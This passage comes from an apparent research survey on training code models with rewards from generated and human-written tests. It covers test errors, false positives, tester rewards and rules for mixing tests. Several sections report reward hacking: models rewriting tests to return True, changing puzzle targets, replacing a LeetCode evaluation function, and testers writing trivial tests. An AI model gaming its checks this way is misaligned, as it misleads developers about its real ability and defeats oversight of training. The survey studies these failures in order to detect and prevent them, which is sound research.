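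The share of false positives among rewarded programs also stayed nearly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The policy was not learning to exploit them, partly because a false positive and a correct program in the same group get the same advantage. Training favours false positives over correct programs only when no correct program in the group passes, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and on the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 faulty programs were different. Training seems to have kept rewarding existing mistakes without teaching the policy a new way to pass faulty tests.

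The audit takes little enough work to be practical. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model, ran them on both suites, and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share predicted well where the false positives would occur.

About half of the failing programs were not actually wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 of them under written rules and attributed many of the failures to faulty additional tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The share of programs with real faults fell from 68.8% to 47.6% as the rules became more complete.

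The 1.60-point loss on leaky held-out problems is weaker evidence. Five of the 47 problems accounted for 60% of the loss, and the difference reversed in a repeat with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct. The findings about the training problems held up better. The audit's correlation with the false positives was 0.81 for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and 0.70 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Zhang then trained both models for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of groups in which only false positives passed. The DeepSeek result is reasonably good evidence against substantial growth, but a rise of about 4 percentage points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. All three models were small and the problems were short, so larger models might still learn to exploit gaps in the tests on longer tasks.

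### Tests that the policy can edit

*Countdown-Code* gives the policy an exploitable error from the start. Each task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must reach a target using every given number once. The policy can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate check compares the answer with the original puzzle to determine the true reward, which is not used in training. Any program that earns the proxy reward without the true reward counts as a hack.

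With reinforcement learning applied directly, two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles. All eight had the same access to the loophole, so access to an exploit doesn't guarantee that a model will find it.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them, or fewer than 200 examples.

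After this fine-tuning, the hacking rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began. Within 100 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had started to hack, and their hacking rates peaked at 80–90% of attempts. Their proxy reward rose while their true reward collapsed. The hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The fine-tuning examples therefore made hacking much more likely for some models but didn't guarantee it.

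A follow-up experiment on three smaller models fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. The models generally began hacking earlier when more of the examples were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three levels, so its earlier resistance was probably due partly to seeing too few examples. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the fine-tuning data by true reward removed the inherited hacking.

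The fine-tuning examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to return "True". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without the examples, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

This is an extreme case, because a test that the policy has rewritten always passes. In most code training runs with generated tests, the policy can't edit the tests, so the experiment is more relevant to agents that work in a repository than to policies that only submit a program.

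### How well the division holds up

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error determines what sort of failure to expect, while the error rate determines how severe that failure is. This explains some apparent contradictions between studies. For instance, Plesner and colleagues found moderate noise tolerable, while another study in the survey found noisy data destructive. The second study replaced correct answers with the model's own wrong answers, so the errors were persistent and matched mistakes the model already tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

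The division is less useful for prediction. Gupta and Joshi treat Zhang's false positives as errors the policy cannot exploit. Yet those errors depend on what the program does, so a policy could in principle learn to trigger them. We know only from Zhang's training runs that these policies didn't. Before a run, developers can look for signs of an exploitable error, such as a shortcut that passes more often than correct programs, but they have no equation like Rad's for this case.

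The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Countdown-Code suggests that the model family matters, since the models that hacked most after contaminated fine-tuning were both Qwen models, while a Llama model of similar size resisted.

Error rates measured on one set of programs may not apply to another. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, but it supports their advice to measure the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

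### What the errors look like on a plot

Suppose we plot the pass rate on the reward suite and the score from a reliable held-out suite, both on the training problems. The table gives the typical pattern for each kind of error.

| Error | Proxy reward | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Random, $J$ above zero | Rises, but by less than the held-out score | Rises more slowly than with clean tests |
| Random, $J$ below zero | Almost flat, with a slight rise | Falls |
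| Persistent, not exploited | Rises, and stays above the held-out score if false positives outnumber false negatives | Rises, sometimes to a lower level |
| Exploitable | Keeps rising | Rises at first, then levels off or falls |

Random test errors can make the pass rate cross the true rate of correct solutions even in a healthy training run. Suppose a test suite passes 20% of incorrect solutions and fails 20% of correct ones. If the model improves from 30% to 90% correct, the pass rate rises only from 38% to 74%, so it starts 8 points above the true rate and ends 16 points below it.

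A suite with $J$ below zero is harder to notice from the reward alone. In Rad's run with $J = -0.1$, accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.16%. Those accuracies imply that the pass rate on the noisy verdicts rose only from about 58.7% to 60.0%. Without the held-out score, the run would appear to have stalled.

For exploitable errors, Gupta and Joshi distinguish a plateau, where the true score stalls while the proxy reward rises, from divergence, where the true score falls instead. They also describe a rebound, where early attempts at hacking fail, the policy moves away from hacking, and a later attempt succeeds. In a rebound, the gap between the two scores might open briefly and close before it opens for good, so a closed gap doesn't rule out later hacking.

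Plotting each problem separately can help when the averages are ambiguous. Random errors affect all problems at similar rates, whereas persistent ones are concentrated in a few. In Zhang's data, repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training problems would have removed about half of the false positives. An exploit that works on every problem, such as rewriting the test, should spread from a few problems to most of them.

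## Training runs rewarded by model-written tests

Plotting pass rates on generated and human-written tests for the same programs throughout training would be the best way to see whether a reward from generated tests diverges from correctness. Few studies include such a plot. Most train a policy on generated tests and report the finished model's benchmark results, which show whether training helped overall but not whether the two pass rates diverged during training.

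### Tests from an untrained tester

Fan and colleagues provide the clearest example of generated tests failing as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on APPS problems, using tests from a model that had not been trained to write them (the tester). In one run, the original model wrote a fixed set of tests before training began. In another, the tester wrote new tests throughout training. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Both runs lasted 150 steps.

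The independent score was accuracy on four benchmarks, with one attempt per problem. The table also includes the best result from ZeroCoder, the researchers' own method, which trains one model to write both programs and tests.

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed tests | Fresh tests | ZeroCoder, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 15.1 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| MBPP | 83.6 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.9 |
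| APPS, introductory | 60.0 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| APPS, interview | 23.3 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 31.1 |
| APPS, competition | 18.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| Codeforces | 8.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| Average | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 | 39.8 |

The drop in the average with fixed tests comes almost entirely from 13 problems. The average gives each APPS level as much weight as a whole benchmark, and the introductory and competition levels have only 60 problems each, so a few problems can change it substantially. The competition level fell from 18.3% to 5.0%, a loss of eight problems, and the introductory level lost five. The changes on the other benchmarks nearly cancel out.

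Fan and colleagues repeated both runs with two other models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 18.0 to 17.1 with fixed tests and 16.6 with fresh ones, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.4 to 29.6 and 30.3. Accuracy fell in all six runs, though in one of them by only a tenth of a point. The tests clearly didn't help, but it is less certain that they did real harm. Fan and colleagues report only final scores for these runs, without curves, so accuracy may have risen before it fell.

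Training the coder and tester together raised the average for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to between 35.1 and 39.8, depending on the version, without any human-written tests in the reward. The improvement may not be due to training the tester, because ZeroCoder also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a different rule.

At each step, the model writes eight programs and eight responses containing tests, and a computer runs every program on every test. A rule called a selector then uses the grid of passes and failures to select the programs that are probably correct. The simplest selector chooses the programs that pass the most tests. The selected programs get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

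Suppose the policy writes some correct programs and some merging programs for the earlier list-grouping problem, and the tester writes eight tests. Five are easy, two catch the merging mistake, and one wrongly requires merged groups. A correct program passes seven tests and a merging program passes six. The all-or-nothing rule gives both a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing, while the selector rewards only the correct programs.

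A single wrong test is therefore enough to make the baselines' reward wrong, and wrong tests were probably common. If 84.4% of the tests were correct, which was this model's rate on LiveCodeBench before training, a correct program would pass all eight tests only about 26% of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

Fan and colleagues attribute the poor results to weak tests, which stop catching faults as the coder improves. Wrong tests combined with a strict rule could explain the results about as well. A run with the selector and an untrained tester would help separate these explanations. The closest experiment to this is an ablation in a version of ZeroCoder that also uses ten labelled problems. When the researchers stopped rewarding the tester for catching faults, average accuracy fell from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above its level before training. The selector remained in place, so a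 more forgiving rule doesn't seem to be enough if the tests are too easy.

### ZeroCoder's noise curve

Fan and colleagues also checked the selector against official tests during training. They randomly chose 300 training problems and, at each checkpoint, calculated the share of selected programs that failed the official tests. This share, which they call the noise rate, equals 1 minus the measured precision of the reward.

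For selectors with fixed rules, the noise rate fluctuated and sometimes rose. Even a steady rate would mean the selector was getting worse, because the noise rate should fall as the policy improves. Suppose half the programs are correct and the selector picks 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, it picks 40 correct and 10 wrong, so the noise rate is 20%. If the policy improves until 60% of its programs are correct, the same selector picks 48 correct and 8 wrong, and the noise rate falls to 14%. To stay at 20%, the selector would have to pick 30% of the wrong programs.

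If the noise curve stays flat while the model improves, the selector is getting worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift and attribute it to the assumptions built into each selection rule. Picking the programs that pass the most tests works only if enough of the tests are reliable. Another selector, CodeT, groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and picks the group with the strongest agreement, which works only if correct programs are reasonably common.

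Errors can also reinforce themselves. ZeroCoder rewards a test when a selected program passes it. If most programs wrongly merge the groups and some tests expect merging, the selector may pick the merging programs. The tester then earns reward for tests that agree with those programs, and the next batch of tests favours the same mistake. Majority-vote rewards have the same weakness and, as Fan and colleagues note, can make performance collapse.

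Even so, every fixed-rule version ended with higher average benchmark accuracy than the untrained model. Noise and accuracy can rise together, since a selector can get worse and still favour correct programs. The noise curve doesn't show the gap either, because it leaves out correct programs that the selector rejects and the researchers don't plot the average reward next to it.

The true noise rate was probably higher than the measured one. The manual check by Li and colleagues showed that the official APPS tests are lenient, so some programs counted as correct in the noise curve were probably wrong.

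### Rewards from a trained tester

A tester that has already learned to write good tests should provide a better reward. CURE, the system for which Wang and colleagues derived the condition on $\mu$, trains a coder and a tester together, and code accuracy, test accuracy and the estimated reward all rise during training. These gains are not evidence about generated tests as a reward, because CURE rewards the coder only for the number of ground-truth tests that its program passes.

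The CURE paper describes its method as needing no ground-truth code, which is accurate because the method uses no reference solutions. It does need labelled tests, which come from CodeContests. Most of the tests there are altered copies of existing ones, so they aren't purely human-written.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a reward based on tests written by an already trained 4-billion-parameter tester. After 150 steps, Qwen's code accuracy, test accuracy, and accuracy when using 16 generated tests to choose among 16 programs had improved about as much as they did with labelled tests. The comparison covers improvements after training, so it doesn't show how the generated reward and the accuracy changed during the run.

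The tester was far from perfect. On CodeContests problems, 72.2% of its tests were correct. Under the all-or-nothing rule, that would make the reward nearly useless for suites of any size. Counting passed tests is much more forgiving. In a related CURE run with a 14-billion-parameter model, a wrong program passed a correct test 36.5% of the time and a wrong test 9.1% of the time. At those rates, $\mu$ is positive if

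$$p_u(1 - 0.365) > (1 - p_u) \times 0.091$$

which holds whenever more than about 13% of the tests are correct. The rates come from a different tester, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but 72.2% is far above it.

The tester also had two advantages that a developer may not have. It was trained with ground-truth tests, so human labels influenced the reward indirectly. It also came from a much stronger coder than the policy, with the tester's own model solving 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems and the policy, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, solving 33.5% before training. A policy that writes its own tests or is stronger than its tester might do worse.

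*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) contains the most informative curve. Its method, UTRL, alternately trains two copies of Qwen3-4B, a tester and a coder. The tester is rewarded for tests that expose faults in the coder's programs, and the coder is rewarded for the share of tests it passes. UTRL uses a reference solution to remove tests with wrong expected outputs before calculating the coder's reward.

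During training, Lee and colleagues plotted the coder's accuracy on 945 separate problems from TACO, using TACO's official tests. They did the same for a run with official tests as the reward. The coder reached 15.3% when trained with generated tests and 15.9% when trained with official ones. The difference is about six problems and could easily be chance. The average share of official tests passed differed more, at 0.391 for the first run and 0.423 for the second. This measure favours the second run because that run was trained to maximise the same quantity.

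The plot shows that training on the two kinds of test led to similar accuracy. It doesn't show the generated reward next to that accuracy, but another of the paper's results allows a rough estimate.

After the first round of training the tester, 62.6% of the original coder's programs failed at least one valid generated test. Lee and colleagues then trained the coder against that tester, and the share fell to 37.5%, which means the share passing every valid generated test rose from 37.4% to 62.5%. Accuracy on the official tests reached only 15.3%. If that figure is for the same coder, the gap between its pass rate on generated tests and its accuracy on official tests was about 47 points after the round. Before the round the gap was at most 37.4 points, since accuracy can't be below zero, so it grew by roughly 10 points or more.

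This gap is very large for a run whose coder ended up almost as accurate as the one trained on official tests. The generated tests were valid, so the gap came from tests that were too easy. When the gap is wide and growing, the pass rate is a poor estimate of correctness, but the tests can still be a useful reward.

The same tests did less well at picking out correct programs. When Lee and colleagues used them to choose one of 32 programs from Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 6.9 points, compared with 13.1 points with the official tests. Choosing a program is probably harder than training because a single wrong program that passes all the tests can displace a correct one, whereas training only requires correct programs to score higher on average.

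After the tester was trained, its generated suites ranked programs more like the official suites did, with the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rising from 0.499 to 0.741. This is encouraging, but the programs came from models that hadn't trained against the tester.

### Replacing the human-written tests

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Code-A1* that generated tests worked slightly better than human-written ones. Code-A1 trains one model to write programs and another to write tests. The second model can read the program before writing tests for it, and a reference solution corrects any wrong expected outputs.

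In the simplest comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with fixed sets of tests, each from a different source, and averaged each trained model's accuracy across the benchmarks HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Source of the fixed tests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.21% |
| Untrained tester | 55.40% |
| Tester fine-tuned on existing tests | 56.22% |
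| "Human annotation" | 56.23% |
| Finished Code-A1 tester | 56.75% |

The half-point advantage over human annotation is too small to mean much. Models may well have written the "human-annotated" tests too, since the training problems come from the synthetic KodCode dataset. At least two of the three benchmarks also rely heavily on automatically generated tests. The experiment therefore supports the claim that several sources of tests work about equally well more than the claim that generated tests can replace human-written ones.

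The untrained tester's result is more surprising. Its tests produced more than four-fifths of the gain from the "human" tests, whereas Fan and colleagues' untrained testers produced no gain. The reference solution probably explains the difference. On a separate benchmark, only about 18% of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter tester's tests were correct, so a reward based on such tests would be mostly noise unless the expected outputs were corrected. If the fixed tests were corrected using the reference solution, like the rest of Code-A1's tests, the tester only had to supply inputs.

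Updating the tests as the coder changed made little difference. The full Code-A1 method, in which the tester keeps adapting to the coder, reached 56.95%, while training on fixed tests from the finished tester reached 56.75%. The advantage over "human" tests was also small for larger models, at 1.01 points with 3 billion parameters and 0.35 with 7 billion.

Code-A1 plots rewards during training but reports independent scores only for the finished models, so the plots can't show when reward and accuracy diverged, if they did.

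One example from the paper shows what a trained tester can add. The task is to find all distinct triples in a list that add up to a target. One program sorted the list and moved two pointers inward from the ends after each match, but did not skip repeated values. It passed all the golden tests and the tests the tester had written before training. After training, the tester wrote a test that a person could also have written, with the list `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` and a target of 0. The program finds −2, 1, 1, moves both pointers, and finds the same triple again.

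### Testers that write easy tests

The tester needs a reward too, and a badly chosen one can make the coder's reward meaningless. In Code-A1, the tester's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha V + (1 - \alpha) D$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that are valid and $D$ measures how difficult they are for the coder. When there are no earlier failed tests to compare with, $D$ is simply the share of tests that the program fails. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 rewards only validity, and setting it to 0 rewards only difficulty.

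Suppose a tester can write one of two five-test suites. In the easy suite, all five tests are valid and the program passes them all, so $V = 1$ and $D = 0$. In the hard suite, the tester gets three of the five expected outputs right. After the reference solution corrects the other two, the program fails three of the five tests, so $V = 0.6$ and $D = 0.6$.

| $\alpha$ | Reward for the easy suite | Reward for the hard suite |
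|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Wang and colleagues found that with $\alpha = 1$, the tester learned to write trivial tests. These inflated the coder's reward, but the coder ended up less accurate than with $\alpha = 0.5$. Anyone who looked only at the coder's reward would have picked the wrong setting. With $\alpha = 0$, the tests were difficult mostly by chance and training became unstable.

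Other systems had the same problem. When Lee and colleagues rewarded UTRL's tester for the proportion of its tests that were valid, without requiring a minimum number, it began writing only a handful of trivial tests. In CURE, a simpler reward, given for tests that every correct program passes, made the tester more lenient. With it, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under CURE's own reward. Coding accuracy fell to 35.3 in Fan and colleagues' ablation, which fits the same pattern.

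A tester can become more useful even as it becomes less accurate. In the best version of ZeroCoder, the share of correct tests on LiveCodeBench fell from 84.4% to 75.2%, while the average share of mutants that each test caught rose from 6.2% to 20.1%. Other versions had similar testers but less accurate coders, so a tester like this doesn't reliably produce a more accurate coder. Developers who track only the share of correct tests could still easily mistake a worse tester for a better one.

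In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) train the tester on false positives, meaning programs that pass the current generated test but fail the human-written tests. Another model writes many programs for each problem, and the tester has to find a fault in the false positives among them. After training, 36.99% of the tests from a 7-billion-parameter tester were correct and exposed a fault in the given program, compared with 16.24% for an earlier method.

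These results measure how well the test-writing model performs. They don't show whether reward would keep tracking correctness if a coding model trained on its tests, although ATGEN reports that the tests are also a better source of reward than earlier ones. The method uses human-written tests to choose its training programs, so developers couldn't also use those tests as a held-out suite.

### When the policy can replace the tests

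In all the runs described so far, the model could only submit a program. The outcome can be much worse if the model can also influence how the program is scored. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems, in an environment where a submission could replace the real evaluation function with its own. They also ran the full set of ground-truth tests on each program and counted it as a hack if it passed its own evaluation but failed those tests.

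Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every observed run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct programs after about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of the model's answers to evaluation problems were hacks, and another 14% were correct but still replaced the evaluation function. Training in a version of the environment without the loophole produced almost no hacks.

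This experiment comes close to producing the ideal plot, because the researchers sorted the programs from each training step by whether they earned the reward and whether they were correct. The share of hacks is the share of programs that earned the reward but were incorrect.

Towards the end of some runs, correct programs that also replaced the evaluation function became less common, while incorrect programs that replaced it became more common. When a program supplies its own evaluation, a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one, so the reward does nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve the problem.

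The policy did not write its own tests to check anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary generated tests. It does show that the 4-billion-parameter model could find such a loophole without being told to exploit it.

### Divergence with human-written tests

Even when people wrote the tests, a training score can rise without any improvement on new problems. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 MBPP problems. The reward was the share of MBPP's human-written tests that a program passed, with a penalty for errors and timeouts. After each round of training, they tested the model on 100 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval.

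One run used only this reward, and a comparison run added supervised training on the model's own attempts. This training taught the model to choose the better of two programs and to repair programs that had failed. Both tasks updated the same small set of added weights (an adapter) that the model used to write code.

| Checkpoint | Training pass rate | HumanEval | Other MBPP problems |
|---|---|---|---|
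| Before training | not given | 79.6% | 63.4% |
| Test reward only, round 4 | 64.9% | 81.6% | 63.8% |
| Test reward only, round 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 63.6% |
| With extra training, round 1 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 63.8% |
| With extra training, round 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 63.2% |

With the extra training, the pass rate on the model-written tests rose by about 10 points between the first and last rounds, while HumanEval accuracy ended 2.2 points below its starting level. This pattern resembles overoptimization of a flawed reward, but the drop equals only between three and four of HumanEval's 164 problems. The researchers used one random seed and don't claim that the drop is statistically significant.

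Batjargal and Tomuro put more weight on signs that the model had changed. By the fifth round, the KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times as large as in the run with only the test reward. The average length of the programs used for the reinforcement learning updates fell from 185 tokens in the first round to 86 in the sixth. They suggest that the extra tasks, one of which has a one-token answer, pulled the adapter away from ordinary programming.

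The extra training is therefore a more likely cause of the decline than the tests. The run rewarded only by the tests is the cleaner control. Its HumanEval accuracy peaked in the fourth round and returned to its starting level in the fifth, while its training pass rate kept rising. Rewarding a model with human-written tests can evidently raise its training score without lasting improvement elsewhere.

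The same pattern in a run with generated tests wouldn't by itself show that the tests were at fault. Fan and colleagues' two failed runs don't show this either, because the researchers measured the final models only on new problems. To show it, developers need a second test suite for the training problems. Even the human-written tests in this control could have been too lenient. Zhang found that MBPP's original tests accept many programs that a larger suite rejects, so the 69.6% may be too high.

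### When the scores stayed together

The table compares the training runs. "Final" means that the independent score comes only from the finished model.

| Run | Who wrote the reward tests | Fixed or changing | Independent score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, fixed tests | Original model | Fixed | Four benchmarks, final | Average fell from 34.7 to 31.1 |
| Fan and colleagues, fresh tests | Tester without training | Changing | Four benchmarks, final | Average fell from 34.7 to 32.9 |
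| ZeroCoder | The policy, also trained as tester | Changing | Four benchmarks, final; official tests on 300 training problems | Average rose to 35.1–39.8; noise sometimes rose |
| CURE, main runs | CodeContests | Fixed | Five benchmarks | Not a test of generated rewards |
| CURE, separate run | Finished tester | Tester fixed | Benchmark accuracy after 150 steps | Comparable to labelled tests |
| UTRL | Tester trained in turn with the coder | Changing | 945 TACO problems, during training | 15.3%, against 15.9% with official tests |
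| Code-A1, fixed tests | Finished tester | Fixed | Three benchmarks, final | 56.75%, against 56.23% with "human" tests |
| Code-A1, $\alpha = 1$ | Tester rewarded only for validity | Changing | Three benchmarks, final | Inflated reward, lower accuracy than with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
| LeetCode | The policy could replace the real tests | Changing | Official tests, during training | Hacks outnumbered correct programs after 80–100 steps |
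| Batjargal and Tomuro, with extra training | People | Fixed | HumanEval and other MBPP problems, each round | Training score rose, HumanEval fell slightly |

A trustworthy source for the expected outputs seems to matter more than whether the tests were fixed or changing, which doesn't separate the successful runs from the failed ones. UTRL and Code-A1 checked every test against a reference solution, and CURE's tester had learned from labelled tests. ZeroCoder's label-free versions are the exception. They relied on agreement between many programs and tests, and their gains were uneven, ranging from 0.4 to 5.1 points for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

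Correct test outputs were not enough when the tester was not rewarded for finding faults. Code-A1 with $\alpha = 1$ still corrected its tests, but they became too easy. In the more successful systems, the tester received more reward for exposing faulty programs. The policy's only intended way to change the score in these systems was to submit a different program, unlike in the LeetCode environment.

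The studies compared here differ in many other ways, so these conditions are plausible explanations more than established causes. All the policies were Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters. The runs were also short. The Code-A1 run lasted 111 steps and CURE's separate experiment lasted 150, whereas DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the precursor of DeepSeek-R1, for 10,400. A run in the LeetCode environment would probably have looked like a success if it had ended after 70 steps.

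## Mixing human-written tests into the reward

Developers can add human-written tests to the reward suite, so that programs failing them no longer earn full reward. But a test that affects the reward can no longer serve as an independent check on the model. Developers must then decide how many tests to add and how much weight to give each.

### Four meanings of "mixing ratio"

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training problems, and 100 of them come with four human-written tests each. On those 100 problems, the developer puts two of the tests into a reward suite with 18 generated ones and holds out the other two. The "mixing ratio" could then be any of these:

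- **Share of problems:** 10% of the problems have human-written tests.
- **Share of the suite:** on those problems, 10% of the reward tests are human-written.
- **Weight in the reward:** this can be anything, since the developer could make the two human-written tests count for half the reward, or give nothing to a program that fails them.
- **Share held out:** half of the human-written tests never affect the reward.

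If every problem has 20 reward tests, only 1% of the reward tests in the run are human-written. "A 10% mix" therefore means little unless the reader knows which quantity was 10%.

### The cost to measurement

When each problem has only a few human-written tests, moving some into the reward makes the held-out suite much more lenient. Suppose a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each test independently. About 6% of wrong programs will pass four tests, and 25% will pass two. If half the policy's programs are correct, the measured gold score is 53% with four held-out tests and 62.5% with two. The gap looks about 9 points smaller even though the programs are the same.

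The developer could instead divide the problems, using all four tests as reward on 50 problems and holding out all four on the other 50. The held-out suite is then as strict as before but covers half as many problems. With one program per problem, the standard error of the gold score rises from about 5 points to about 7.

On the 50 held-out problems, the reward comes only from generated tests, as it does on the 900 problems without any human-written tests. If the problems are similar, the gap measured there is a fair estimate for most of the training set, though it's probably too high for the 50 problems with a mixed reward. Holding out whole problems seems better when human-written tests are rare. When every problem has them, developers need to divide the tests within each problem to measure the gap under the mixed reward.

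### How the tests are combined

Suppose a problem has 18 generated tests and two human-written ones. A program that passes all the generated tests but fails both human-written ones scores 0.9 if the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and 0 if the reward requires passing every test.

In an example group of four programs, one is correct, two have faults that only the human-written tests catch, and one crashes on every input. Under the average, the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.406. The correct program gets a GRPO advantage of $0.3/0.406 \approx +0.74$, and each faulty one gets $0.2/0.406 \approx +0.49$. Under the all-must-pass rule, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each faulty program gets an advantage of −0.58.

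The table adds two rules. "Half weight" makes the human-written tests count for half the reward. "Gate" gives a reward of 0 to any program that fails a human-written test, and every other program's reward is the share of generated tests it passes. The last column assumes that one generated test is wrong because it is based on the same misreading of the problem as the faulty programs, so the faulty programs pass it and the correct program fails it. Each cell lists the advantages of the correct program, the two faulty ones and the crashing one.

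| Rule | All tests right | One generated test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.74, +0.49, +0.49, −1.72 | +0.66, +0.53, +0.53, −1.73 |
| Half weight | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +1.39, +0.02, +0.02, −1.43 |
| All must pass | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gate | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The rule for combining tests matters more here than the number of human-written tests. With two human-written tests, a gate makes the faulty programs' advantage negative, while under a plain average the developer would need 18 just to bring it down to zero.

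The all-must-pass rule has a different weakness: human-written tests can't correct the result when a wrong generated test rejects a correct program. Adding a test can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so it can only remove false positives. A gate can correct the result, but only by trusting the human-written tests completely. If those are as strict as the flawed ones in SWE-bench Verified, correct programs will get no reward.

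A related problem offers some experimental support for gates. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewarded programs for being both correct and fast. When the two rewards were added together, 35.8% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs were correct after training. Requiring both qualities for any reward gave 46.2%, and a rule that gave wrong programs the lowest reward and fast correct ones a bonus gave 47.6%. The sum did badly because fast but wrong programs still earned part of the reward. With a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, the sum did only about 2 points worse. The parallel is loose, since speed and correctness often conflict, whereas two kinds of correctness test should mostly agree.

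### Whether partial credit helps

If none of the four programs is correct, the all-must-pass rule gives the policy nothing to learn from, while an average still ranks the failures. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ranking improves the policy. They trained three models on 3,521 problems for 768 steps, basing the reward on either the share of tests passed or whether the program passed them all. They also repeated one comparison with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of 403 new problems solved in one attempt and in 16.

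| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit didn't reliably help. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but with 16 attempts the all-or-nothing reward was ahead in all four comparisons. In the first row, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training but later lost its lead, so a short run could have given the wrong impression.

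To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the policy's 16 programs passed every test. They applied one small update based on the pass rates and checked whether a known correct solution became more likely. Its probability barely rose, because some of the 16 programs contributed changes that increased it and others contributed changes that reduced it.

They then had a language model sort the failing programs into those that needed only a small fix and those that took a wrong approach. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems. On 116 of these (36.5%), the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable one. For example, the task in one problem is to replace each entry of a matrix with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied all the entries into one enormous integer and then divided passed 84% of the tests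 before running out of time.

This is a particular concern for mixed suites, where a wrong approach can get a high pass rate by passing many easy generated tests. Giving harder tests more weight may not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues weighted tests by difficulty, the first model in the table solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% in 16, no better than with the plain pass rate. But they did not weight tests by whether they were human-written or generated.

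Other results favour partial credit, including those from *PaCoRe*. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* gives a program a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of its pass rate. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on three sets of tests, using either this reward or an all-or-nothing one. Partial credit raised the LiveCodeBench score by 0.6 points on their final tests, 0.9 on an existing set, and 1.2 on tests that had not been checked for invalid inputs. Gains this small could be noise, but the largest was on the unchecked tests, where a correct program was most likely to fail because a test was wrong.

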